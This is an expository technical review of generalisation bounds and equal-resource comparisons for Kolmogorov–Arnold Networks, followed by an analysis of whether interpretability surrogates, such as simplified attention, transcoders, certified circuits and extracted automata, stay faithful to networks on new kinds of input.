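Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Generalization Bounds and Model Complexity for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, proved a bound on a KAN's generalisation gap, measured in loss. It uses three numbers for each layer l:

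- B_l is the sum of the absolute values of the layer's coefficients, such as the heights of its spline bumps.
- c_l is the steepest slope of any of the basis functions, the fixed shapes that the coefficients multiply.
- ρ_l is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs.

For a KAN with L layers, each of which outputs zero when its input is zero, they combine these into one measure of complexity:

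R = (ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_L) × [Σ_l (B_l·c_l)^(2/3)]^(3/2)

If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never changes by more than the network's output does, then with high probability

gap ≤ 144·D·R·√log(2dp)/n + terms that depend only on n and the confidence level

Here n is the number of training examples, and D is the square root of the sum of all their squared input values. The widest layer has d nodes, and at most p basis functions feed any one node. (The full version multiplies the first term by another logarithm, or by 1 if that is larger.)

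The numbers of nodes and basis functions appear only inside a logarithm. With d = 100 and p = 1,000, the square root is 3.49, and ten times as many nodes would raise it by only 9%. But extra nodes usually bring extra coefficients, which increase B_l. A finer spline grid also raises the bound, because halving the width of the bumps doubles their slope. Depth can raise the bound even more. If every layer can double distances, the product of the Lipschitz constants is 8 for three layers and 64 for six.

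*Layer-wise Lipschitz-Product Control for Deep Kolmogorov--Arnold Network Representations of Compositionally Structured Functions* (2026) proves that, for functions built from simple operations, there is a KAN whose product of Lipschitz constants stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of inputs. However, training may not find that KAN.

The bound can easily be vacuous. Suppose 10,000 training inputs each have length 1, so that D = 100. Suppose also that the KAN has three layers that can each double distances, with B_l·c_l = 100 in each layer and the same d and p as before. Then R is about 4,160 and the first term of the bound is about 21,000, even though the loss cannot exceed 1.

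The theorem also does not establish that KANs generalise better than MLPs. Zhang and Zhou compare its bound with an earlier one for MLPs and find that the two are similar when the networks are about equally complex. The KAN's bound is lower only if a KAN can represent the task with less complexity than an MLP can.

### Comparing the bound with measured gaps

Zhang and Zhou trained KANs on four simulated datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, making 1,000 passes through each. For the two image datasets, the KANs received 1,000 features from a pretrained AlexNet instead of pixels. Zhang and Zhou plotted R^(2/3) over the course of training beside the difference between test loss and training loss. The two curves had much the same shape in all six cases.

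But they had rescaled each complexity curve so that its lowest value was zero and its highest value equalled the final gap. The plots therefore don't show how close the bound is to the gap. Many other quantities, such as the number of passes through the data, also rise during training, so a match within one run is much weaker evidence than a correct ranking of different networks.

Their only comparison between networks used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. On two simulated datasets, dropout reduced the generalisation gap from 0.33 to 0.03 and from 2.41 to 0.06, and the complexity measure fell too. This is encouraging, but there are only two pairs of networks, and anyone who knew which ones had used dropout would probably have ranked them correctly without the measure.

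The spectral bound did poorly at ranking networks in Jiang and colleagues' 2019 study. That is a reason for caution, because that bound also relies on how far each layer can stretch its inputs. KANs need a similar test that varies depth, width, grid size and training method.

### Later bounds

Li, Ding and colleagues, in *Generalization Bounds for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) and Enhanced KANs*, base their bounds on Lipschitz complexity. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), this depends on each layer's Lipschitz constant and on norms of its coefficients, so it is related to Zhang and Zhou's measure. To lower it, Li, Ding and colleagues added layers that cannot increase distances, and introduced a new penalty on the coefficients. They report better generalisation on complex data. This supports limiting the slopes during training, but a penalty can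 help even if the bound does not predict generalisation well.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, take account of how training works. They study KANs with one hidden layer, two classes and ordinary gradient descent. They assume that, at the random starting point, some direction of change in the parameters would move every training example's score towards its correct label, by at least γ per unit of change. If the network is wide enough and trains for long enough, its expected test loss is at most a constant times

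[log⁴(n) + log²(n/δ)] / (γ⁴·n)

where δ is the chance that an unlucky starting point makes the guarantee fail.

The bound falls almost as 1/n, much faster than the 1/√n typical of the earlier bounds. But γ is small in practice. Wang and colleagues measured values between 0.05 and 0.10 on three artificial tasks, using KANs with 512 hidden nodes. With γ = 0.1, even if the unstated constant were 1, it would take about two billion training examples to bring the bound below 1. The width condition also contains a factor of 1/γ⁶, which is a million in this case.

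The theory was more useful for predicting trends. It implies that accuracy should stop improving beyond some width, and that longer training should eventually help only on the training set. In experiments on MNIST and artificial data, accuracy levelled off at about 24 hidden nodes, and test accuracy after about 256 training steps. Many other theories would predict the same pattern, and the bound does not predict either number.

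Wang and colleagues also measured γ for ReLU networks with the same number of parameters, and the KANs had larger values on all three tasks. At 512 hidden nodes, the KANs' values were about 2 to 5 times as large. This suggests that KANs suit such tasks, but the tasks were chosen to match the structure of a KAN, and the comparison does not include test errors.

### Why the bounds do not depend on readability

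Calculating these bounds doesn't require looking at the curves. For x between 0 and 1, the curves x and sin(100x)/100 both have a maximum slope of 1, so they have the same Lipschitz constant, but the first is a straight line and the second has about 16 waves. The line 50x is as easy to read as x, yet its Lipschitz constant is 50 times larger.

One large curve and a thousand tiny ones can have the same sum of coefficients, B_l. Pruning a KAN may lower its generalisation bound and make the network easier to read, but the bound falls because the coefficients or slopes shrink, whether or not anyone can interpret the remaining curves.

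A reader who looks at the curves one at a time, without following them through the layers, can also miss how the layers amplify each other. If the first layer computes 10x and the second computes sin(z), each curve is smooth and familiar, but together they compute sin(10x), which bends up to 100 times as sharply as sin(x). The bound reflects some of this amplification through the product of the Lipschitz constants.

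### KANs and MLPs with equal resources

A bound cannot replace a direct comparison of KANs and MLPs. Early comparisons often favoured KANs by giving the two types of network different resources. A KAN with five grid intervals and cubic splines has 11 parameters per connection, compared with one in an MLP. By the formulas in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024), this KAN also needs about 262 arithmetic operations per connection, compared with two in an MLP. The paper therefore compares networks with equal numbers of parameters, and then networks with equal amounts of computation.

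| Task | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of data | 8 | MLP better on 6, KAN on 1, about equal on 1 |
| Images | 8 | MLP better on all 8 |
| Audio | 2 | MLP better on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP better on 1, no consistent winner on the other |
| Fitting formulas, equal parameters | 8 | KAN better on 7 |
| Fitting formulas, equal computation | 8 | KAN better on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about equal |

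The KANs therefore did better mainly at fitting known formulas, and most of their advantage disappeared when both networks used the same amount of computation.

When Yu and colleagues then gave the MLPs learnable spline activations, the MLPs matched or beat the KANs on every formula task. The splines also brought the MLPs level with KANs on the two tabular datasets where the original MLPs had not beaten KANs, but they barely helped on images. So the benefit seems to come from having flexible curves somewhere in the network, without needing a separate curve on each connection. An MLP with spline activations can be as accurate as a KAN but lacks a KAN's readable first layer.

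Yu and colleagues used the test data to select their results, recording the best test score reached during training and then plotting the best networks of each size. They did this for both KANs and MLPs, but tried different sets of designs for each. Outside the image and formula tasks, most of the MLPs also had normalisation layers, which the KANs lacked. These choices could affect close results, though they seem unlikely to explain why MLPs won on all eight image datasets.

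They also trained networks to recognise digits in three stages, first 0–2, then 3–5, then 6–9, with one pass through each group. With about 400,000 parameters, the KAN scored 95% on the last group and 0% on the first two after the final stage. The MLP scored 88% on the last group and 74% and 65% on the others. Liu and colleagues had reported that KANs resisted this kind of forgetting, but they had tested them on curves of one variable, where new data affected only a few spline bumps.

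Results since 2024 have been more favourable to KANs in some fields. Wang and colleagues plot published results on classifying DNA sequences. Replacing the MLP parts of a larger network with KAN layers improved scores on most of the datasets. However, we cannot conclude from such a result that the learned activation functions caused the improvement unless both networks have the same number of parameters and use the same amount of computation.

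### Noise and inputs outside the training range

Flexible curves can fit both patterns and noise. In the simulation where dropout cut the gap from 0.33 to 0.03, Zhang and Zhou had multiplied the true values by random noise with a standard deviation of 20%. The noise had an average variance of about 0.11, and the gap without dropout was about three times that, so the KAN needed protection against overfitting. Zhang and Zhou did not train MLPs on the same data, so the result does not show whether KANs are more sensitive to noise than MLPs.

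A KAN can also be inaccurate on inputs outside its training range. Suppose one of its curves has learned y² perfectly for y between −1 and 1, using ten grid intervals and a SiLU term with a weight of 1. At y = 2, the spline term is zero, so the SiLU term alone gives 1.76 instead of 4. If the next layer takes the exponential, the output is 5.8 instead of 54.6.

Replacing the curve with the formula y² would fix this completely. But a different formula can fit almost as well inside the range:

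2.15·(1 − cos y) − 0.007

Between −1 and 1, this function matches y² with an R² of 0.9995, above the 0.99 threshold Bagrow and Bongard used to count recognisable curves. At y = 3, it gives 4.3 instead of 9, and for larger y it starts to fall.

A good fit inside the range therefore does not guarantee that a recovered formula will extrapolate better than the splines. Thakolkaran and colleagues' formulas had mixed results against their KANs, and whether formulas have an advantage in general is still unknown. Researchers could test this on real data by fitting the KAN and choosing the formula using only the middle of the range, then comparing both on the measurements at the edges. Knowledge of the subject can also help. A physicist who knows that a quantity keeps growing could reject the cosine without extra data.

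### Activation functions learned for each task

ReLU networks tend to fit their training data with fairly simple functions. Many researchers believe that this tendency, known as the simplicity bias, explains much of the networks' ability to generalise. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used learned activation functions to study what kind of function each task requires, and looked for tasks where the simplicity bias does harm.

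They represented an activation function as about 50 points joined by straight lines, usually over the range −5 to 5. The search for a good shape has two nested loops:

1. The inner loop starts an MLP from new random weights and trains it on part of the training data, keeping the activation function fixed.
2. The outer loop measures the loss on another part of the training data and adjusts the 50 points to reduce it.

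The process then repeats with different starting weights and a different split of the data. In a KAN, the curves and the rest of the network adapt to each other in a single training run. Here the activation function has to work across many runs, so it depends more on the task and less on one network's random starting weights.

To measure a network's complexity, Teney and colleagues drew straight lines between pairs of training inputs and added up the changes in the network's output along each one:

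total variation = average over pairs of Σ_k |f(x_(k+1)) − f(x_k)|

If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 along a line, its total variation is 1. If it rises to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again, the total is 3.

On four image classification datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, learned activation functions gave little or no improvement over ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it found a smooth variant very similar to the widely used GeLU. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like shapes that performed just as well. Activation functions with different shapes can therefore work equally well, and a reader who saw only the wave might wrongly conclude that the task required an unusual function.

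The results changed when the same networks had to predict the class as a number, for example outputting 7 for a picture of a 7. Learned activation functions then clearly beat ReLU, especially when the search started from a flat line. Their shapes were more irregular, and the trained networks had higher total variation. More complex networks tended to be more accurate on this task, but complexity and accuracy had no clear relationship in ordinary classification. This makes sense because two similar pictures may have very different numbers as labels, so the output has to change abruptly.

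Teney and colleagues also used 16 tabular classification datasets, on which ordinary MLPs often do worse than ensembles of decision trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap. The best variant, which sometimes beat the trees, passed each input feature through its own learned curve before an otherwise standard MLP. These curves are as easy to plot as those in a KAN's first layer, but the MLP can still combine them in complicated ways.

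The best level of complexity varied between the tabular datasets. On some, simple functions did best and ReLU was nearly good enough, while on others accuracy peaked at much higher complexity. This is a problem for any method that treats a simple surrogate as a sign of good generalisation, because a short tree or a smooth curve might mean that the network has failed to fit sharp changes in the data.

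Complexity also does not fully explain generalisation. On the house-number dataset SVHN, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions had different accuracies at the same total variation. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues for studying the value of simplicity separately for different kinds of image task, using a frequency-based measure.

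The learned shapes can be of only limited help in forecasting generalisation. The outer loop uses labelled examples that the inner loop did not train on, so the search already measures how well each network generalises. A forecast would have to apply what the search found to another task. Teney and colleagues report that activation functions learned on one task can help on related tasks, which suggests that such a forecast might work when the tasks are similar enough.

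### Do more readable KANs have lower test errors?

Smoothness is one measurable part of readability. Bagrow (2026), in *KANs need curvature*, notes that the usual KAN penalty depends only on the average size of each curve, so a smooth curve and a jagged one of the same size receive the same penalty. He proposes penalising curvature, measured by integrating the squared second derivative along each curve and summing over all the curves, so a straight line adds nothing to the penalty.

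Bagrow trained KANs on 14 physics formulas with no penalty, the usual penalty or the curvature penalty. The table shows some of the results, each the median of five runs. Test error is the root-mean-square error.

| Formula | Error, no penalty | Curvature, no penalty | Error, curvature penalty | Curvature, curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂)/(m₁ + m₂) | 0.0013 | 60.2 | 0.0009 | 29.0 |
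| q(E + Bv sin θ) | 0.0751 | 112 | 0.0560 | 36.6 |
| μ√(B_x² + B_y² + B_z²) | 0.0038 | 2,340 | 0.0054 | 258 |
| β(1 + α cos θ) | 0.0089 | 95.4 | 0.0161 | 20.4 |

The curvature penalty gave the smoothest curves for all 14 formulas. Compared with no penalty, it lowered the test error for four, raised it for nine and left one unchanged. The increases were mostly small, so the penalty is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to read the curves.

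The same results give a rough test of whether smoother KANs have lower test error. Comparing the three training methods two at a time on each formula gives 42 pairs. The method with smoother curves had the lower error in 22 pairs and the higher error in 19, with one tie. Kendall's τ is therefore (22 − 19)/42 = 0.07, close to the zero expected if smoothness and error were unrelated. The comparison uses medians for three training methods rather than scores for many separate networks. The data also came from exact formulas, and smoothness might matter more with noisy measurements.

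The curvature penalty did matter when the curves had far more flexibility than they needed. With 200 grid intervals and one common optimiser, a KAN trained on exp(sin(πx) + y²) had a test error of about 0.5 without the penalty and about 0.001 with it. Like penalties on tree size, the curvature penalty helped most when training without it went badly wrong.

The number of curves is another possible measure of readability. In *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) tested eight combinations of three changes to KANs: gates that remove connections, extra links that skip layers, and a choice of which layer produces the output. On ten standard formula-fitting problems, the gates alone made the networks smaller but raised test error on every problem. Combining the gates with either of the other changes generally made the networks smaller and more accurate.

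On the concrete data, the version with all three changes used 64 connections instead of 351, and its test error was 4.87 instead of 4.91 MPa. On the simulated ecosystem, removing connections made forecasts worse, sometimes much worse. Two KANs with equally few connections could therefore have very different errors, depending on the task and on how training removed the rest.

Recognisable curves are no more reliable as a guide to generalisation. Bagrow and Bongard fitted sin(x + y²) fairly well with a standard KAN in which none of the curves resembled a sine, a straight line or a parabola. Their earlier S2KAN experiments included a network that predicted poorly even though simple expressions matched every curve.

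These studies compare average results for different training methods. A proper test would compare the readability of many individual KANs with their measured generalisation gaps. It would also need to fix the grid, depth and penalty within each comparison, because all three can change how readable a KAN is and how much it overfits.

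## Does a surrogate still match the network on new kinds of input?

A surrogate can forecast a network's behaviour on out-of-distribution data only if it still matches the network there. High fidelity on familiar inputs doesn't ensure this. The most controlled test so far used small language models that learned to match brackets.

### A network that matches brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] { } ). Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, and training sequences had at most ten levels of nesting. Friedman and colleagues scored predictions only for closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets, so the network had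 to use information from far back in the sequence.

They trained on 200,000 sequences and tested on four sets of 20,000. The structure of a sequence is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, so ( [ ] ) and { ( ) } have the same structure.

| Test set | What is new | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Only the types of bracket | 100% |
| Unseen structures, length up to 32 | The structure | Nearly 100% |
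| Unseen structures, length over 32 | The structure | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | Deeper nesting, up to 20 levels | About 75% |

The network has two layers, each with one attention mechanism. At every position, this mechanism computes a query and a key, which are lists of 32 numbers. The weight that position i gives to position j is

weight(i, j) = exp(q_i·k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m)

where q_i is the query at position i, k_j is the key at position j, and the sum covers all positions up to i. The weights add up to 1, and the mechanism outputs a weighted average of information from those positions.

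Plots of the keys and queries suggested that the network solves the task in two steps. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. For example, after ( [ ] the depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at that depth is the round one, so the next closing bracket must be round.

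### Three simplifications

Each surrogate was a copy of the network with simpler attention in the second layer. Friedman and colleagues made the copies in three ways:

- To reduce the number of dimensions, they collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which these vary most. They kept the first few directions and discarded the rest.
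- To cluster the keys and queries, they sorted each into groups of similar lists, then replaced every list with the average of its nearest group.
- For one-hot attention, they gave all the weight to the position that already had the most. Unlike the other two methods, this one doesn't depend on any data.

A surrogate using only four of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction as the network on nearly 100% of the seen structures. On unseen structures, agreement fell considerably, although the network was still almost always right. The surrogate based on clustering had the same problem. Judging the network by these surrogates would have underestimated how well it generalises.

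However, the seen structures are an unusually easy test, because a new sequence is likely to repeat a structure from training only if it is short. Ten brackets can form only 42 structures, while 30 can form about 9.7 million (slightly fewer with a limit on depth). The longest sequence in this test set had a length of 30. Friedman and colleagues also drew new sequences from the training distribution without selecting them by structure. Nearly all had unseen structures, and the results were almost identical to those for the long unseen structures.

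By the usual definition, the long unseen structures are close to in-distribution data, so the four-dimension surrogate failed on ordinary new sequences. The test with shorter unseen structures reduces the difference in length but may not remove it. Only the depth test is clearly out-of-distribution.

One-hot attention matched the network well on both seen and unseen structures. On deeper nesting it matched less well and was slightly more accurate than the network. The network often gave the most weight to the right bracket but spread too much over others. Suppose the network gives a weight of 0.4 to the correct round bracket and 0.3 to each of two square ones. The square brackets total 0.6, so the average may favour the wrong answer. One-hot attention puts all its weight on the round bracket and gets the answer right, so someone studying that surrogate would never see this kind of error.

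Friedman and colleagues also compared the network's errors on the depth test with those of an eight-dimensional surrogate. The surrogate did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the network often succeeded. At familiar depths, both tended to make the same mistake, attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low, but at greater depths their mistakes differed. The surrogate could therefore help explain some of the network's errors at familiar depths, but not at new ones.

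### How simplification loses weak features

SVD does not necessarily keep the directions that matter most to the output. Suppose one feature moves a network's internal representation by 3 units either way, and an independent feature moves it by 0.5 units either way in a perpendicular direction. Their variances are 9 and 0.25, so keeping only the first direction preserves 97% of the total variance but removes all the representation's information about the second feature.

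Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that networks can learn such lopsided representations even when both features matter equally. They trained a four-layer MLP on lists of 32 binary inputs. It had two separate outputs:

easy = A
hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy output copies one input, and the hard output is 1 when an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The network computed both perfectly on held-out data, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of that layer's two main directions of variation showed two clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature. Someone who saw only the plot might conclude that the network had not learned the hard feature.

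Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the difference but did not remove it. Lampinen and colleagues report that some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weaken or reverse the bias.

In their experiment, dropping the hard feature would be easy to notice because one of the two outputs would become a guess. The loss can go unnoticed only if the weak feature hardly affects the output on familiar inputs. This can happen in the bracket task, where one prominent direction in the keys and queries records whether the depth is odd or even. That is enough to tell the levels apart when a sequence has only two. With six levels, depths 2, 4 and 6 look the same in that direction, so the surrogate needs the finer information about depth that the simplification may have removed. This would also explain why the surrogate often attended to a bracket two levels away from the right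 one.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to out-of-distribution data as well as the training data might reduce the problem. In their plots, the network seems to represent depths beyond ten partly in directions that barely vary in the training data, so SVD on deeper sequences might keep those directions. This requires examples of the new inputs, but not their labels. Without such examples, a researcher would have to predict which directions the network will use. Friedman and colleagues could not do this without analysing the earlier layers, although forecasts from internal structure have succeeded in some other cases.

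### Computer code in other languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD test on a more realistic task. They trained networks with four layers and 16 attention mechanisms to predict the next character in about 202,000 Java functions with at most three levels of brackets. They simplified one attention mechanism at a time and measured the simplified network's agreement with the original on new Java functions, on Java functions with deeper nesting, and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

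When the original network's prediction was correct, the surrogate matched it consistently more often on Java than on the other languages. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification, but each test compared only three trained networks. Deeper nesting in Java had no visible effect on agreement. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in human-written code, other clues in the surrounding text also indicate which bracket comes next.

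The drop was small for spaces and Java keywords, which nearby characters often determine, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. The largest drop involved an attention mechanism that seems to act as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. With 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated names was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for another language. An average over all characters would mostly hide this drop.

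The surrogates also agreed less with the original network overall on characters that the network got wrong. This is a problem for forecasting errors, because those are the predictions a surrogate most needs to match.

Surrogates can stay faithful on some new kinds of input. Friedman and colleagues also trained networks to translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. When the verb "jump" appeared in new combinations, the surrogates were as faithful as before. Earlier research had found that networks which generalise well on this task represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to the training data would also suit the new combinations. On longer sequences, fidelity dropped slightly but consistently.

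### A formula that generalised better than its network

A surrogate can also be much more accurate than the network on new inputs. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, extracted formulas from graph networks, which process a set of objects and the connections between them. One learned function computes a message for each pair of connected objects. Another uses the sum of the messages an object receives to make a prediction about that object. In a simulation of planets, the messages could act as forces and the prediction could be a planet's acceleration.

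The method has four steps:

1. Train the network with a penalty that pushes most parts of each message towards zero.
2. Search for a short formula that reproduces the message function, and another for the prediction function.
3. Replace both functions with their formulas.
4. Fit the constants in the combined formula again, using the original training data.

Searching for the two formulas separately makes the problem much easier. If each has a billion candidates, there are 10^18 possible pairs but only two billion separate candidates to test.

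On simulated physics, this often recovered the correct force law. For springs and two gravity-like forces, the messages closely matched a linear combination of the true forces, with R² values of at least 0.977. For electric charges, the same penalty gave R² values below 0.01, but limiting the messages to two or three numbers raised them to about 0.95 or more.

Cranmer and colleagues then applied the method to a simulation of about 216,000 dark matter halos, which are clumps of matter held together by gravity. The task was to predict the overdensity at each halo, meaning how far the local density exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average. The extracted formula was

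overdensity = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M), where e = Σ_j (C₄ + M_j)/(C₅ + (C₆r_j)^C₇)

Here M is the mass of the halo, M_j and r_j are the mass and distance of each neighbour, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. Heavier and closer neighbours contribute more, as expected from physics.

To test generalisation, Cranmer and colleagues removed the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1, meaning a density more than twice the average. They trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula from it, which had the same form as before. The table gives the average absolute errors.

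| Model | Halos used for training | Held-out dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

On the new kind of input, the network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by only 10%. The formula was less accurate than the network on the training data, so anyone choosing by training error alone would have picked the model that generalised worse. This is one dataset and one kind of shift, but it shows that a network can help researchers find a formula that generalises better than the network does.

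However, someone who used the formula's success to predict the network's error would have expected about 0.09 and been badly wrong. The final step of the method also weakens the link between the two models. Cranmer and colleagues fitted the formula's constants to the true overdensities, which made it more accurate, but nothing in that fit required it to match the network.

By the triangle inequality, the two models' predictions must have differed by an average of at least 0.018 on the training halos and 0.053 on the dense ones. A researcher could have measured this disagreement without labels, but could not have used it to tell which model was wrong.

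When the surrogate and the network disagreed on unseen bracket structures, the surrogate was usually wrong, but on the dense halos the network had the larger average error. A surrogate can also keep agreeing with a network where the network is less accurate. In Eshbaugh's housing experiment, the network's error rose sharply in the highest income group while fidelity barely changed.

### Replacement models for language models

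Researchers now build surrogates for parts of much larger networks. A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP layer in a language model. It has many more units, called features, than the layer does, but a training penalty keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as "inside an acronym". *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports training transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

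Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLP layers at once with a cross-layer transcoder and kept the original attention mechanisms. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts.

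That figure comes from deliberately difficult prompts, which the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Because the original model completed every prompt correctly, the test can't show whether the replacement model repeats the original's mistakes.

Small errors in each layer can add up. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers. If each replacement independently preserved the final answer 96% of the time, all 17 together would preserve it only about half the time. The transcoder's input distribution also changes, because it is trained on the original model's internal values, but in the replacement model earlier approximations have already altered its inputs.

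To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They record the transcoder's errors on that prompt, add them back as fixed corrections, and hold the attention weights constant. The corrections force the output to match the original network's exactly. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, so, like other local surrogates, the model may be wrong on inputs less similar to that prompt.

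A better test is to change the internal values and see whether both models respond the same way, which Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. They found that the original model's responses generally went in the direction their explanations implied, with some deviations. They tested changes around chosen prompts, so the results don't show how well the replacement model would match the original on a new kind of text.

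### A surrogate that memorised something the network had not

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple case in which a transcoder learns the wrong mechanism. The original network outputs the absolute value of each input separately:

y_i = max(0, x_i) + max(0, −x_i)

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these two terms for each input. Olah then repeated one example, with the first three inputs set to 1 and the rest to 0, in the transcoder's training data. The transcoder developed a feature, absent from the original network, that detected this example and produced its whole output at once.

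The penalty on active features caused this, because memorising the repeated example requires only one active feature, while treating the inputs separately requires three. The effect required both the repetition and the penalty, and repeating the example in 5% of the data was enough.

The error appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose a memorised feature adds x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 to each of the first three outputs, and no other feature is active nearby. For the repeated example, with inputs 1, 1, 1, the surrogate correctly gives 1, 1, 1. For inputs 0.9, 1, 1, it gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, but the network would give 0.9, 1, 1.

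Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian as well as its outputs. The Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy example, changing x₁ affects only y₁ in the original network, but the memorised feature makes it affect three outputs in the transcoder. Penalising this difference removed the memorised feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted.

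Olah describes these results as preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in large models, where features share the same units. Matching the Jacobian on training inputs constrains the transcoder only near those inputs. This should help with small changes to the inputs, but a new kind of text could still activate mechanisms the transcoder never had to reproduce.

### Explanations that stay the same when the examples change

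Another approach is to keep only the parts of an explanation that do not depend on a few particular examples. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that can perform some task, such as recognising crocodiles, without the rest. The circuit a method finds can change when a researcher adds or removes a few photographs. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem and cites Friedman and colleagues as part of the motivation.

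They run an existing method 1,000 times, each time deleting examples at random. With their settings for images, a component enters the certified circuit if more than 95% of the runs would include it, and stays out if more than 95% would exclude it. They leave undecided components out too. The theorem says that, with 99.9% confidence, no certified decision would change after up to r additions, deletions or substitutions in the set of examples, where

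r = log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down

Here τ is the required share of runs and p is the chance of deleting each example. For images, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6 give r = 1, so the guarantee covers a single change to a set of 50 photographs. For tasks with the language model GPT-2, r ranged from 8 to 59. The largest value came from giving each of 100 prompts a 99% chance of deletion, which leaves an average of one prompt per run.

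The guarantee covers which components the method selects, not whether the circuit agrees with the network on new inputs. Anani and colleagues tested the circuits on several kinds of new image by switching off the rest of the network. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-101, a standard image network.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
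| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Objects outside the network's categories | 81% | 93% | 98% |

Anani and colleagues conclude that certified circuits generalise better. But the circuits are very poor surrogates for the network on the hardest images. If the circuits are right on 94% of the photographs chosen to fool classifiers and the network is right on 7%, the two must disagree on at least 87% of them. A researcher who relied on the circuits would expect the network to do very well on images it almost always gets wrong.

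The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because each class has its own circuit, which is tested only on images assigned to that class. A crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. The last row of the table suggests that something like this may be happening, since the circuits gave the assigned label 98% of the time on images of objects that none of the network's labels describe. Anani and colleagues also report each circuit type at whichever size scored best on the test images, so the reported sizes depend on the test labels.

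There is better evidence that certification makes the explanations more stable. When Anani and colleagues repeated the circuit search on the new kinds of image, certified circuits generally overlapped more with their original versions than ordinary circuits did. Pictures of what the components respond to also suggest that the method can remove misleading cues. For digital watches, it kept components that respond to watch faces and left out many that respond to hands and wrists.

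If the full network still uses the components for hands and wrists, they may contribute to its failures on unusual photographs. Removing them from the explanation would then make those failures harder to predict.

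## Can interpretation forecast a network's behaviour on unseen data?

A surrogate can be useful even where it disagrees with the network, because those inputs are good places to look for the network's mistakes. Researchers have found failures this way in networks with perfect test scores. More recent studies try to predict how a network will behave on a new kind of data from measurements taken only on familiar data.

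### Disagreements that lead to errors

In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav described how to extract a finite automaton from a recurrent network that accepts or rejects strings of characters. A finite automaton reads a string one character at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked "accept". For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of a's needs two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far".

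The method uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that builds an automaton from the answers to two types of query. The simpler type is whether the network accepts a particular string, which a researcher can answer by running the network. L* gives two prefixes the same state if adding the same ending to both has produced matching answers for every ending tried so far. In the even-a's example, "b" and "aa" share a state, but "a" has a different one.

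L* also requires checking whether its automaton matches the network on all strings, but nobody can run a network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore divided the network's internal states into regions and treated each region as one state of a second automaton. They searched for strings on which the two automata disagreed and ran the network on those strings to see which automaton was wrong. L* used the string to correct its own automaton if that was the one at fault, and otherwise the method divided the regions more finely.

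Each correction comes from a string on which the network departs from a simple rule, either because the rule is too simple or because the network is wrong. One network had learned to recognise simplified email addresses with perfect accuracy on its training and test sets, but the extraction showed that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. A search like this can prove that errors exist, but it does not estimate how common they are. Judging whether the network's answer is correct also requires a person or a known rule.

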